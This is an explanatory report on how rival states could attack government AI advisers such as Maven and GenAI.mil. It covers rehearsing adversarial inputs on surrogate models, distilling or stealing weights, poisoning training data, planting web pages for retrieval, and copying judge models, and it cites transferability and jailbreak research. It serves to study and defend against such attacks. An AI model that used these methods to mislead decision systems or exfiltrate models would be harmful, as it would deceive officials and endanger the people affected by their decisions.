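# Adversarial attacks on government AI decision-support systems by attackers who hold a similar model

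## AI advisers in government, and attackers who hold a similar model

A decision-support system is software that gives officials or commanders assessments, options or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on complex decision trees; developers now mostly train them on data, so they learn patterns nobody wrote down. An AI adviser is a decision-support system that answers questions and recommends actions in words. It runs on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text.

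AI decision-support software makes mistakes, and an opponent can try to cause them. A government that expects a rival to consult a particular model can manipulate that model's inputs, for example by repainting a vehicle, planting a web page or moving troops, so that the model gives a wrong answer that helps the attacker. The defender's model is called the target model. The attacker seldom has a copy of it, but may have a surrogate model, which it uses in place of the target model to design and test the attack. A surrogate is of little use unless attacks transfer, meaning that an attack designed on one model also succeeds on another.

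### Maven, GenAI.mil and the vetting of academics

The Maven Smart System, now supplied by the software company Palantir, is the US military's main AI platform for command and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a programme to label drone footage. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (Reuters, in Newsmax, 2026) reports that the platform analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles. *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (Tom's Hardware) describes Palantir's public demonstrations, in which image-recognition algorithms trained on millions of labelled pictures draw yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. A separate component, the "AI Asset Tasking Recommender",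 proposes a weapons platform and munition for each target. Palantir says that the software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, which makes Maven a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon.

Use of the Maven Smart System grew fast during the war with Iran in 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 in September. At the same conference, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. Both men were promoting the system, and neither gave an error rate.

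Maven's language model is harder to identify. Reuters reported that Maven used Anthropic's Claude. Early in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered personnel to remove its products from national security systems. In August a federal judge found those actions "illegal and baseless" (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). An attacker without good intelligence would therefore have to guess which model to practise on.

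The models behind GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial language models, are easier to identify. Officials unveiled the portal in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added government versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok on 31 August 2026. The Department of War, the administration's new name for the Department of Defense, announced at the time that more than 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used the portal. The models may handle sensitive but unclassified information. Much of the work is clerical. Vincent describes ChatGPT Mil, OpenAI's version, as a tool for document-heavy tasks in planning, policy, logistics and administration. A chatbot acts as an AI adviser when an officer asks it to compare two supply routes or judge what a foreign ministry meant by a statement, but not when it fills in a travel form.

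Gemini on GenAI.mil also uses retrieval, in which a system fetches documents for a model to read before it answers. According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, it grounds its answers in cached Google search results, and some service members have complained that this could corrupt its data. Their concern is reasonable, since anyone can publish a web page. GenAI.mil now offers three models, and the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* tells users that they can get a first, second and third opinion. Whether that protects them against a deliberate attack depends on transfer, that is, on whether a page that misleads Gemini also misleads the other two models.

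The automated vetting of Pentagon-funded academics is less far along. The Pentagon pays for publishable research at universities and tries to establish whether recipients have ties to China or other adversaries. A federal inspector found that it had two overseers for some 27,000 research awards, Military Times reported. The Pentagon responded in January 2026 with security measures that include "identifying and developing automated vetting and continuous monitoring capabilities where practicable", according to the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. This describes a plan and leaves open whether a working system exists yet. The Transportation Department already uses AI to check research applicants, according to *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants* (Graham, 2026).

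David Cattler, a former head of the agency that screens people for security clearances, told Military Times that such tools are "for decision support to help the people, the human analysts". For example, the software might check the foreign organisations on a disclosure form against a blacklist, and an analyst would judge what a match means.

Few rules govern systems of this type. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover software that ranks targets or courses of action for a commander. They attribute this gap to a presumption that such software preserves human judgement, which they reject because the system has already framed the choice by the time a person makes it. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's advice when other evidence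 should make them doubt it. An attacker who misleads only the software relies on that tendency.

### The attack as a formula

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model gets it wrong. Let $f$ be the target model, $x$ an honest input, say an aerial photograph of a tank, and $y$ the correct answer. A function $L$ measures the model's error, that is, how far its answer lies from $y$. The attacker chooses the change $d$, no larger than a budget $e$, that makes the error as large as possible:

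$$d^{*} = \arg\max_{\|d\| \le e} \; L\big(f(x + d),\, y\big)$$

The budget keeps the change unnoticeable, or at least within the attacker's means. For a photograph, it may cap how much each pixel can change. For a document, it is harder to define, but it could limit the number of altered words or require that the text still read naturally. For a column of real vehicles, it is fuel, time and risk. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer $t$ instead makes $L(f(x+d), t)$ as small as possible. States will usually want this version, since an adviser that merely answers oddly is of little use to them.

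To solve the problem directly the attacker needs white-box access: possession of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that its inner workings can be computed. The attacker can then calculate, for every pixel, which direction of change raises the error. Black-box access is the ability to see only a model's answers, or nothing of it at all. An attacker in that position can work on its own model $g$ instead,

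$$d_g = \arg\max_{\|d\| \le e} \; L\big(g(x + d),\, y\big)$$

and then present $x + d_g$ to $f$. The attack has transferred if $f(x + d_g) \neq y$. The target model appears nowhere in the second formula, so whatever the attacker knows about $f$ has to go into the choice of $g$.

A toy model illustrates how an imperfect surrogate weakens an attack. Suppose that $f$ adds up 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and outputs "tank" when the total is above zero. The photograph scores 40. The attacker can change each pixel by one shade of grey, which nobody would see. An attacker who knows the true weights can change every pixel in the direction that lowers the score, which reduces it by 100, so $f$ no longer outputs "tank". If the attacker has only a surrogate whose weights match the sign of the true ones for 75% of the pixels, three quarters of the changes lower the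 score and one quarter raise it. The score still falls by 50, which is enough for the attack to succeed. At 65% agreement it falls by only 30, and the attack fails. Real models are far more complicated, and why attacks transfer between them is a separate question, but the example shows that an attack can succeed even when the surrogate is a fairly poor copy.

Researchers report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wanted, by a stated criterion. The same experiment can yield very different rates depending on whether the criterion is that the model gave a wrong answer or that it gave the answer the attacker had picked. The rate also depends on what the attacker knew about the defences. An adaptive attack is one whose designer knew the defence it had to beat. Testing a defence only against attackers who don't know about it is a weak test.

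An attacker's model $g$ can come closer to a government's model $f$ than the secrecy of government work would suggest, because so much of the software is commercial. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman note that congressional offices largely use the same products as the public. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* relays a CNN report in which a former senior official said of the tools that military and intelligence analysts use, "The internal tools are mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick." That is one anonymous person's description, though GenAI.mil fits it. A rival can also approach the target by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers so that it behaves similarly. According to a Reuters review mentioned in Military Times' *Pentagon scrutinizes foreign research ties at 30 US academic institutions* (2026), Chinese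 military researchers have used the outputs of US models to train domestic systems.

An ordinary ChatGPT account gives an attacker black-box access to a model similar, but not necessarily identical, to ChatGPT Mil. It does not reveal the weights, or any instructions, settings or documents that the Pentagon may have added.

### Misleading what a system perceives, concludes or recommends

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a realistic hypothetical case in which analysts use an AI system to find and rank targets. The system combines intercepted communications, satellite images of concealed vehicles and posts by civilians who have noticed troops nearby. It returns a ranked list with confidence levels and estimates of collateral damage. An analyst picks a target, and the system matches it with available aircraft and munitions. An adversary could interfere at several points, each requiring different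 work.

An attacker could target the system's perception. Paint or netting can change how a vehicle looks to the camera so that the detector draws no box around it, or a dummy can make the detector draw a box around the wrong object. The formula fits this setting best because whether an object is a tank has a correct answer, and a person who looks at the same picture can often see the mistake.

An attacker could also mislead the system through documents instead of images. Fake posts about troop movements would do this in the example. So would a misleading web page that Gemini retrieves, or a grant application whose author has worded an affiliation so that the software finds no match. The model may interpret every sentence correctly and still reach a false conclusion, because the sentences are false or because someone has selected them to mislead. An analyst has to check the sources to catch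 this, which is much of the work the system was meant to save.

An adversary can also target the system's recommendations, without falsifying anything. It could time a real exercise and a real statement so that an AI adviser recommends that its government back down or strike first. Success is hard to define here because the right response to a crisis is disputed, so the formula has no agreed $y$. An experimenter has to specify in advance which recommendation counts as a success for the attacker.

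Mistakes also carry over from one stage to the next. Wood and colleagues place decision-support systems within the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop of the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, in which software first builds a picture of the situation, then generates and ranks courses of action from that picture. If the software mistakes a dummy tank for a real one at the start, it can end up producing a well-argued option to strike it. Wood and colleagues also insist that a criticism of one type of military AI will not always apply to another. The same caution applies to attacks, since a high success rate against an image classifier is weak evidence that an attack would work on a chatbot that gives advice on a blockade.

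### The position of a state attacker

A state can change the input to a defender's model more easily than a hobbyist can. A hobbyist has to get an altered file to the model, but the defender's sensors and analysts already collect information about the state's forces, radio traffic and public statements. The state can alter what they collect by moving a ship.

It edits only part of it, though. Write the input as $(a, s)$, where $a$ is what the attacker controls and $s$ is everything else the defender has, such as allied reporting or an informant. The attacker does not know $s$. The best it can do is to pick a change that works well on average over its guesses about $s$:

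$$\max_{\|d\| \le e} \; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\, L\big(g(a + d,\, s),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Fooling a system that combines many sources is harder than the earlier problems, and each source that the attacker cannot manipulate adds to the difficulty. Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources, according to Tom's Hardware. A decoy that looks real on camera may give off no heat and send no radio signals. However, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that a system becomes more exposed as it takes in more data, especially when militaries mix secret intelligence with commercial and open-source material. An extra source protects the defender if the attacker cannot feed it false data. Otherwise, it gives the attacker another way in.

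A state attacker also has the advantage of money and staff. It can train several surrogate models, pay people to study the defender's procedures, and rehearse thousands of times in private. However, it may get only one attempt at the real attack. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts will work about 97% of the time, but a single attempt during a one-off crisis still has only a 30% chance. A failed attempt also carries a risk for the attacker, because people who see satellite pictures of a feigned mobilisation may respond to it even if the software ignores it.

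The attacker also often cannot see whether the attempt worked. The adviser's answer appears on a screen in another country, and the officials who read it may act for other reasons or do nothing visible. How serious this is depends on the system. An enemy whose decoy draws a missile knows that the decoy worked, and at 340 strikes a day it could learn a good deal about what Maven's users take for a target. An applicant for a research grant learns the outcome and can apply again. The Pentagon told Military Times that it does not disclose the criteria or weighting of its threat assessments, but the Department of War (2026) publishes a decision matrix that its components use in security reviews of research proposals, so the applicant has some information about how proposals are judged. A state that stages a crisis for an AI adviser is worst off, because it gets one attempt and perhaps no feedback,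 and its success depends on how well the surrogate matched the target.

### Ordinary error, data poisoning and intrusion

Decision-support systems can fail without an attacker. According to a CNN report based on four anonymous sources and summarised in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East in 2026 because an intelligence report placed nuclear weapons components on board. Officials reportedly called off the operation after they found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The Hindustan Times account adds that the chatbot had combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence. Neither account mentions an attacker, so the case belongs under ordinary error. But a hostile state might have wanted to cause the same result, and an investigator who had only the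 faulty report might struggle to tell whether it came from an attack or a mistake.

Data poisoning means planting false or crafted material in a model's training data, which changes the model itself. ExecutiveGov describes a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a language model produce gibberish whenever a trigger word appeared. An adversarial example changes what the model receives in use and leaves the model as it is. The same false web page can serve either purpose. It poisons the training data if a developer collects it. If a retrieval step fetches it when an official asks a question, it is an adversarial example, the kind of attack discussed here, which the attacker can rehearse on a surrogate beforehand.

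Intrusion means breaking into the system to alter its weights, its files or the data on its way in. The attacks described here don't require a break-in, because the misleading material arrives by the same route as honest material. However, an intruder who only copies the weights has a perfect surrogate for these attacks, so $g$ equals $f$ and the second formula reduces to the first.

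## How an adversary obtains a similar model

A Microsoft red team, meaning employees who attack their own organisation to find its weaknesses, tested whether it could copy and mislead a machine-learning model inside Azure, the company's cloud-computing service. The non-profit research organisation MITRE records the exercise in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The team gathered information about the model, entered the company network with a valid account, and found and copied the model file and training data. With white-box access to the copy, it designed misleading inputs offline. It then sent these to the production system through an exposed interface, confirmed that they worked, and replayed them to achieve its goal.

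In Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* (2021), Hyrum Anderson, who worked on the security of Azure's machine learning, gave more detail about what appears to be the same exercise. The model assigned each job a user requested to a physical machine. The red team used its offline copy of the model to work out which requests would make the model overload one machine. It then logged in under a different account, made those requests and ran programs that used up the machine's capacity, which cut off the other jobs there.

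Unlike MITRE, Anderson said that the team rebuilt the model from training data and other material that anyone on the service could view, and that the result was "likely not identical to the production model". If he is right, an approximate copy was good enough. He said the team worked offline because it did not know what monitoring the live model had. A foreign intelligence service would have the same reason to work offline. The exercise was a single authorised attack on a system that allocates hardware, and neither account gives a success rate, so it shows that the method can work but not how often. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) generalises from the company's experience that attackers steal a model as a step towards evading it.

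An adversary has at least five ways to get a model to practise on.

| Route | What it costs | How close the copy comes |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the same commercial model | An account, perhaps through a reseller | The same model or a near relative, with black-box access only |
| Download open weights | Nothing for the file, but hardware to run it | An exact copy of the base model, if the defender built on that model |
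| Distil the model through its public interface | Thousands to millions of questions | An imitation, best on the kinds of question the attacker asked |
| Steal the weights | A hacking or spying operation | An exact copy, including private training if the thief takes the defender's own version |
| Train a stand-in on public data | Modest computing and knowledge of the task | A crude substitute that may often disagree with the target |

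### Buying access, and the order of June 2026

The easiest way to test an attack on a commercial model is to open an account, but the tests then run on the vendor's computers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company keeps customer data from its Claude Fable 5 model for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. An attacker who tried a thousand versions of a diplomatic statement on the model would leave a record of all of them.

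Vendors also refuse to sell to some customers. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. This ban makes access harder but does not prevent it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers who evade the ban by spreading traffic over large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed in unrelated customers' requests to hide the pattern.

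On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed a much broader restriction. It directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a more advanced model for cybersecurity, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To make sure it complied, the company switched both models off for all customers. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but the government did not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) judges that the order most likely rested on the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately tell a company that it needs an export licence.

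Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. This is a different concern from foreign states rehearsing attacks on AI advisers. The administration lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic withdrew the models, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

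An order of this kind is a crude defence against rehearsal. This one also took the models away from American customers, and a state that had already trained an imitation on Fable 5's answers would have kept the imitation.

### Downloading open weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Many leading Chinese models are open, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly keep theirs private, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The download is free, but running a large model takes a lot of hardware. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked with open-weight models of up to 1.6 trillion weights in *JudgeStealer*. At one byte per weight, a model of that size would fill the memory of twenty 80-gigabyte processors, which any state could obtain but most hobbyists could not.

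A ministry may have good security reasons to build its decision-support system on an open-weight model, since it can run the model on its own machines and keep its questions from an outside company. But any adversary can download the same base model, study it with white-box access, and practice attacks without a vendor monitoring them. This route is less useful against GenAI.mil, because its Gemini and ChatGPT models come from companies that keep their main models closed.

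### Distillation and the accusations against Chinese developers

An attacker who can't download the weights can train an imitation. It sends the target model $f$ a long list of questions $x_1, \dots, x_n$, records the answers, and adjusts the weights $\phi$ of its own model $g$ until the two models' answers differ as little as possible:

$$\min_{\phi} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(g_\phi(x_i),\, f(x_i)\big)$$

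This training pushes $g$ to agree with $f$ only on questions like those the attacker asked. An imitation trained on programming tasks may write code like the original's but give different advice about a blockade. Distillation doesn't require a break-in, and developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over using it on a competitor's model without permission.

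According to The Indian Express' *Is China really stealing AI from American companies?*, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with it. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It cited network addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies as evidence. It also claimed to have traced accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

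In June Anthropic wrote to US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had carried out the largest distillation campaign against it so far. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays Reuters' account of the letter. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment. According to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on 8 September about "industrial-scale" campaigns from China, and Anthropic said seven Chinese laboratories had targeted Claude since its first disclosure. OpenAI announced on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot AI, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot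 AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Moonshot had earlier denied developing its models through distillation.

The Chinese Ministry of Commerce rejected the US advisory as groundless. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote its argument that distillation is a neutral technique that US companies also use. That is true, but it doesn't answer the allegation about fraudulent accounts. The allegations still call for caution because the accusing companies compete with the accused and hold the logs that could settle the matter. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* also notes that the disclosures do not measure how widespread the practice is in China. Charles O'Neill, whose US company sells access to Chinese models, told The Indian Express that the accusers exaggerate how much of those models'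 ability comes from copying.

How much Chinese developers gained matters less for an attack on a government AI adviser than for trade policy. If Anthropic's figures are even roughly right, outsiders collected millions of answers from a model that they could not lawfully buy. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have also bought logs of other people's conversations, which give them answers without their having to ask the questions. Anthropic claims that newer safeguards have cut what distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but distillers can still use the answers they have already saved.

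According to Anthropic, the campaigns mainly targeted programming, tool use and step-by-step reasoning. This attacker does not need those skills, and a model that has learned them from Claude will not necessarily make Claude's mistakes. In one exception, DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria so that the grades, which record Claude's preferences, could guide the training of its own model.

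### Copying a model's judgement

Companies already use language models as judges that score other models' answers, compare two answers or rank several. An AI adviser does something similar when it ranks courses of action, and an attacker would like to predict that ranking. JudgeStealer, a method developed by Sun and colleagues, tries to copy a judge model. It assumes the attacker is an ordinary user who can see the judge's verdicts but not its inner workings.

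The attacker needs fewer questions because the method asks the judge only for scores. If a judge gives one answer 8 and another 5, the attacker can infer which it would prefer in a direct comparison. Sun and colleagues tested several models and found that preferences inferred from scores matched the judges' direct comparisons 88.7% of the time on average. After each round, the attacker uses the imitation to help choose the next questions, favouring examples that differ from earlier ones, leave the imitation uncertain, or may bring out a bias in the judge. The attacker then trains the imitation on a mix of old scores and the inferred comparisons and rankings, so that it does not get worse at one task while learning another.

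The judges included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The imitation's highest accuracy across the experiments was 73.3% on single scores, 87.0% on comparisons between two answers and 71.6% on rankings. Random guessing would get about half of the comparisons right. These figures concern the quality of answers to everyday instructions, and they don't measure how well an imitation would predict a model's ranking of military options.

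The small number of questions needed is perhaps the more worrying result. Sun and colleagues treat about 2,000 as a normal number and about 300 as a small one. The accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, so three of them could have gathered enough for a normal run. Anthropic recognises distillation campaigns by huge volumes of repetitive questions, but a careful attacker who wants to copy one narrow kind of judgement need not produce that pattern. Distillation also tends to make later attacks transfer better, though an attacker can seldom question the government's own version and usually has to distil the public one.

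### Stealing the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research institute RAND, identifies 38 distinct ways someone could steal a model's weights. They include exploiting software flaws, using stolen passwords, tampering with suppliers' products, bribing or coercing staff, and entering the building.

The RAND report also defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop. The first should stop amateurs, and the second should stop professionals looking for an easy opportunity. The third should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The fourth should withstand standard operations by the most capable state cyber services, and the fifth should withstand their top-priority operations. A vendor who wants to keep a model from a major rival state therefore needs at least the fourth level, and perhaps the fifth if obtaining that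 model is a top priority for the rival.

An attacker who steals the model from its vendor gets the base model without the government's private training. Only the government's own servers, or a contractor's, hold the version with that training. An intruder who can reach those servers may have more useful options than copying the model, such as reading the officials' questions. Anderson told his audience that "internal models are not safe by default". The Azure team had an easier time because, by his account, any user could access the material for a usable copy.

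### Training a stand-in on public data

An attacker may not need to interact with the target. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, tested whether a simple program trained on public data could serve as the surrogate for language models. The language models read a summary of a connection between computers (how long it lasted, how many bytes each side sent) and decided whether it was normal traffic or some kind of attack.

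Li trained the surrogate, a standard program that combines many small decision trees, on five public collections of such records. The attacker could change only what its own computer controls, such as the number of packets it sends, and not the other side's replies. In the largest collection, the attacker could change 27 of 83 measurements. Li allowed changes of 1% to 50% of each measurement's range and regarded those below 15% as plausible in practice. Li designed every altered record on the surrogate, without querying the targets, and then gave it to seven language models and two conventional programs. Li counted an attack as successful if the target misclassified a record that it had classified correctly before the change.

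| Public data | Language models (average) | Decision-tree program | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 28.6% | 32.0% | 0.9% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 29.3% | 32.7% | 6.4% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 69.1% | 47.8% | 22.2% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 54.0% | 7.5% | 1.4% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 30.8% | 44.1% | 3.9% |

The surrogate agreed with the language models on only 25% to 68% of the records, depending on the model and the data. The attacks still worked, and they worked about equally well when Li replaced the surrogate with a small neural network or a simple linear formula. Across eight combinations of model and data, the average success rate was close to 50% for all three kinds of surrogate.

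One of Li's checks makes these figures less impressive. On the RT-IoT2022 data, changes designed on the surrogate fooled the language model LLaMA3-8B 60.7% of the time, but random changes of the same size fooled it 45.2% of the time. Most of the success therefore came from the model's general fragility. The surrogate added about 16 percentage points on that data and about 4 on HIKARI-2021. Officials have reason to worry about a system that random changes can fool so easily, but its failures are weak evidence of the value of owning a similar model.

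Li also tested the attacks only by changing numbers in a record, not by sending altered traffic over a network, so nobody knows whether the disguised attacks would still have done their damage. Some changes would have required sending a fraction of a packet, which is impossible. Rounding to whole numbers cut the success rate by 22% to 26% at the larger budgets on the one collection where Li checked.

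This route suits narrow tasks for which public data exist, such as spotting intrusions or recognising vehicles in photographs. It is much less promising against an AI adviser, because no public dataset contains the answers it gives officials.

### What a copy of the base model lacks

Even an exact copy of a commercial model is only one part of what officials use. Let $M_\theta$ be the base model with weights $\theta$. The attacker can rehearse on the left-hand system below, while the government consults the right-hand one:

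$$g(x) = M_{\theta}(x), \qquad f(x) = M_{\theta + \Delta}\big(p,\; R(x),\; T(x),\; x\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change that private fine-tuning makes to the weights, $p$ is the system instructions, $R(x)$ is the documents the system retrieves, and $T(x)$ is the results from any tools it uses. The attacker may have to guess all four.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples, did not protect the models in Li's study. On CIC-IDS-2018, attacks succeeded against two fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 at rates of 77.3% and 74.2%, slightly above the 70.2% for a smaller Qwen3 that Li had not fine-tuned. But Li fine-tuned the models on the same public data used to train the surrogate. A government that fine-tunes on secret reports does not give the attacker this help, and Li did not test that case.

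System instructions are the standing text that a model receives before each question. They might tell an adviser to list the arguments against every option, or to treat foreign press statements as unreliable. Sun and colleagues note that a judge's verdicts can depend on the wording of its instructions and the order of the answers. Li found that the advantage of having a surrogate disappeared when the same model received the same measurements in JSON, a common data format, instead of the original layout. Random changes then worked at least as well as those designed on the surrogate.

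Classified documents are harder to guess than instructions. A single informant's report that a mobilisation is a bluff could reverse the advice that the attacker saw in rehearsal. Tools create a similar problem for the attacker, because a system that can look up a ship's track or query a database of military units can check a claim that the model alone would have to accept.

The version can also change, sometimes under the same name. When Fable 5 returned after the June order, it passed some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026). An attacker who had rehearsed such a task in early June could have encountered a different model in July. Anyone copying a model also has to keep up with new releases. Anthropic reported that when it launched a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign,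 MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

An attacker who doesn't know the system's instructions, documents or model version can guess at each and average over the guesses. Five guesses for each make 125 combinations, which a state could manage. Averaging helps only if the real system resembles some of the guesses. To check that, the attacker would have to test the real system and risk detection by the monitoring that the Azure team avoided by working offline.

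## Why an attack built on one model can work on another

An attack designed on a surrogate model works on the target only if the same change to the input shifts both models' outputs in the same direction, and shifts the target's output far enough to change its answer. Two very small models can show how this works.

### Two models with three inputs

Suppose that each model reads three measurements of a vehicle, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs "tank" when the total is zero or more. The surrogate $g$ and the target $f$ have different weights:

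$$w_g = (3,\,-2,\,1), \qquad w_f = (2,\,-1,\,-1)$$

The attacker wants the target to miss the tank and can raise or lower each measurement by 0.1. Its best plan on the surrogate is to lower each measurement that has a positive weight and raise each one that has a negative weight, so $d = (-0.1,\, +0.1,\, -0.1)$. The scores then change by

$$w_g \cdot d = -0.3 - 0.2 - 0.1 = -0.6, \qquad w_f \cdot d = -0.2 - 0.1 + 0.1 = -0.2$$

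The first two changes lower both scores. The third lowers the surrogate's score but raises the target's, because the two models give that measurement weights of opposite sign. The target's answer therefore flips only if its margin, the distance between its score and zero, was below 0.2.

With the target's own weights, the attacker could have lowered its score by 0.4. The surrogate delivers half of that. For any two models of this kind, the fraction is

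$$\text{carry-over} = \frac{\sum_i w_{f,i}\, \operatorname{sign}(w_{g,i})}{\sum_i |w_{f,i}|} = \frac{2 + 1 - 1}{4} = 0.5$$

This formula uses only the signs of the surrogate's weights, which give the direction of each measurement's effect. A surrogate can therefore produce a perfect attack even if the sizes of its weights are badly wrong, provided the signs are right.

The attacker can't see the target's margin. The attack works on a vehicle that scores 0.15 on the target and fails on one that scores 0.3, but the test on the surrogate looks the same in both cases. The attacker therefore has a reason to make larger changes than the surrogate requires. If the vehicle scores 0.3 on the surrogate, changes of just over 0.05 flip the surrogate's answer but lower the target's score by only about 0.1. Changes of 0.1 lower the target's score by about twice as much.

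A surrogate helps an attacker more when the target has many inputs than it does in this three-input example. With three inputs, an attacker who chose at random whether to raise or lower each one would have a three in eight chance of lowering this target's score by at least 0.2. With many inputs, random changes mostly cancel out. In the earlier example of a 10,000-pixel photograph, they typically move the score by about 1, whereas changes chosen using a surrogate that matches 75% of the signs move it by 50.

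In a real model, the gradient takes the place of these fixed weights. It lists how fast the score changes with each input value, and it differs from one input to the next. Nobody can tell from the weights of two large models how well an attack built on one will work on the other, so researchers measure this by experiment.

### Jailbreaks tested on 20 open models

Much of the evidence on transfer between language models comes from jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbreak's success is fairly easy to define, since the model either gives harmful help or doesn't. A state that attacks an AI adviser usually wants a misleading assessment or recommendation, which the adviser is not trained to refuse. Jailbreak results are therefore indirect evidence about such an attack.

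Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion weights. They applied 33 known jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 adversarial inputs, and collected ten answers to each input from every model, or about two million answers. Another language model scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). From the ten scores $s_1, \dots, s_{10}$ they computed two quantities:

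$$\text{strength} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} s_j, \qquad \text{success} = \max_j\, s_j$$

They measured strength on the surrogate and success on the target, and counted an attack as successful if its best score reached 0.5.

The researchers collected ten answers to each input because a model's answers to the same input vary a lot. For nearly one input in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1. But taking the best of ten overstates how well an attack would work with only one attempt, which may be all a state gets when it tries to mislead an official.

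To compare the models, Angell and colleagues looked at their internal representations, the long lists of numbers into which a language model converts text before it produces an answer. They gave every model the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded the list at the end of each instruction, four fifths of the way through the network. For each instruction, they then found the 100 others whose lists lay closest to it. If $N_f$ is the set of all these neighbour links in model $f$, and $N_g$ the same set in model $g$, the similarity of the two models is the number of links they share divided by the number that appear in either:

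$$m(f, g) = \frac{|N_f \cap N_g|}{|N_f \cup N_g|}$$

Two models that share 50 of each instruction's 100 neighbours have a similarity of 50/150, or 0.33. Two models with unrelated representations would share about one neighbour by chance, giving a similarity of about 0.005. The measure uses only which instructions are neighbours, so it can compare models whose lists differ in length.

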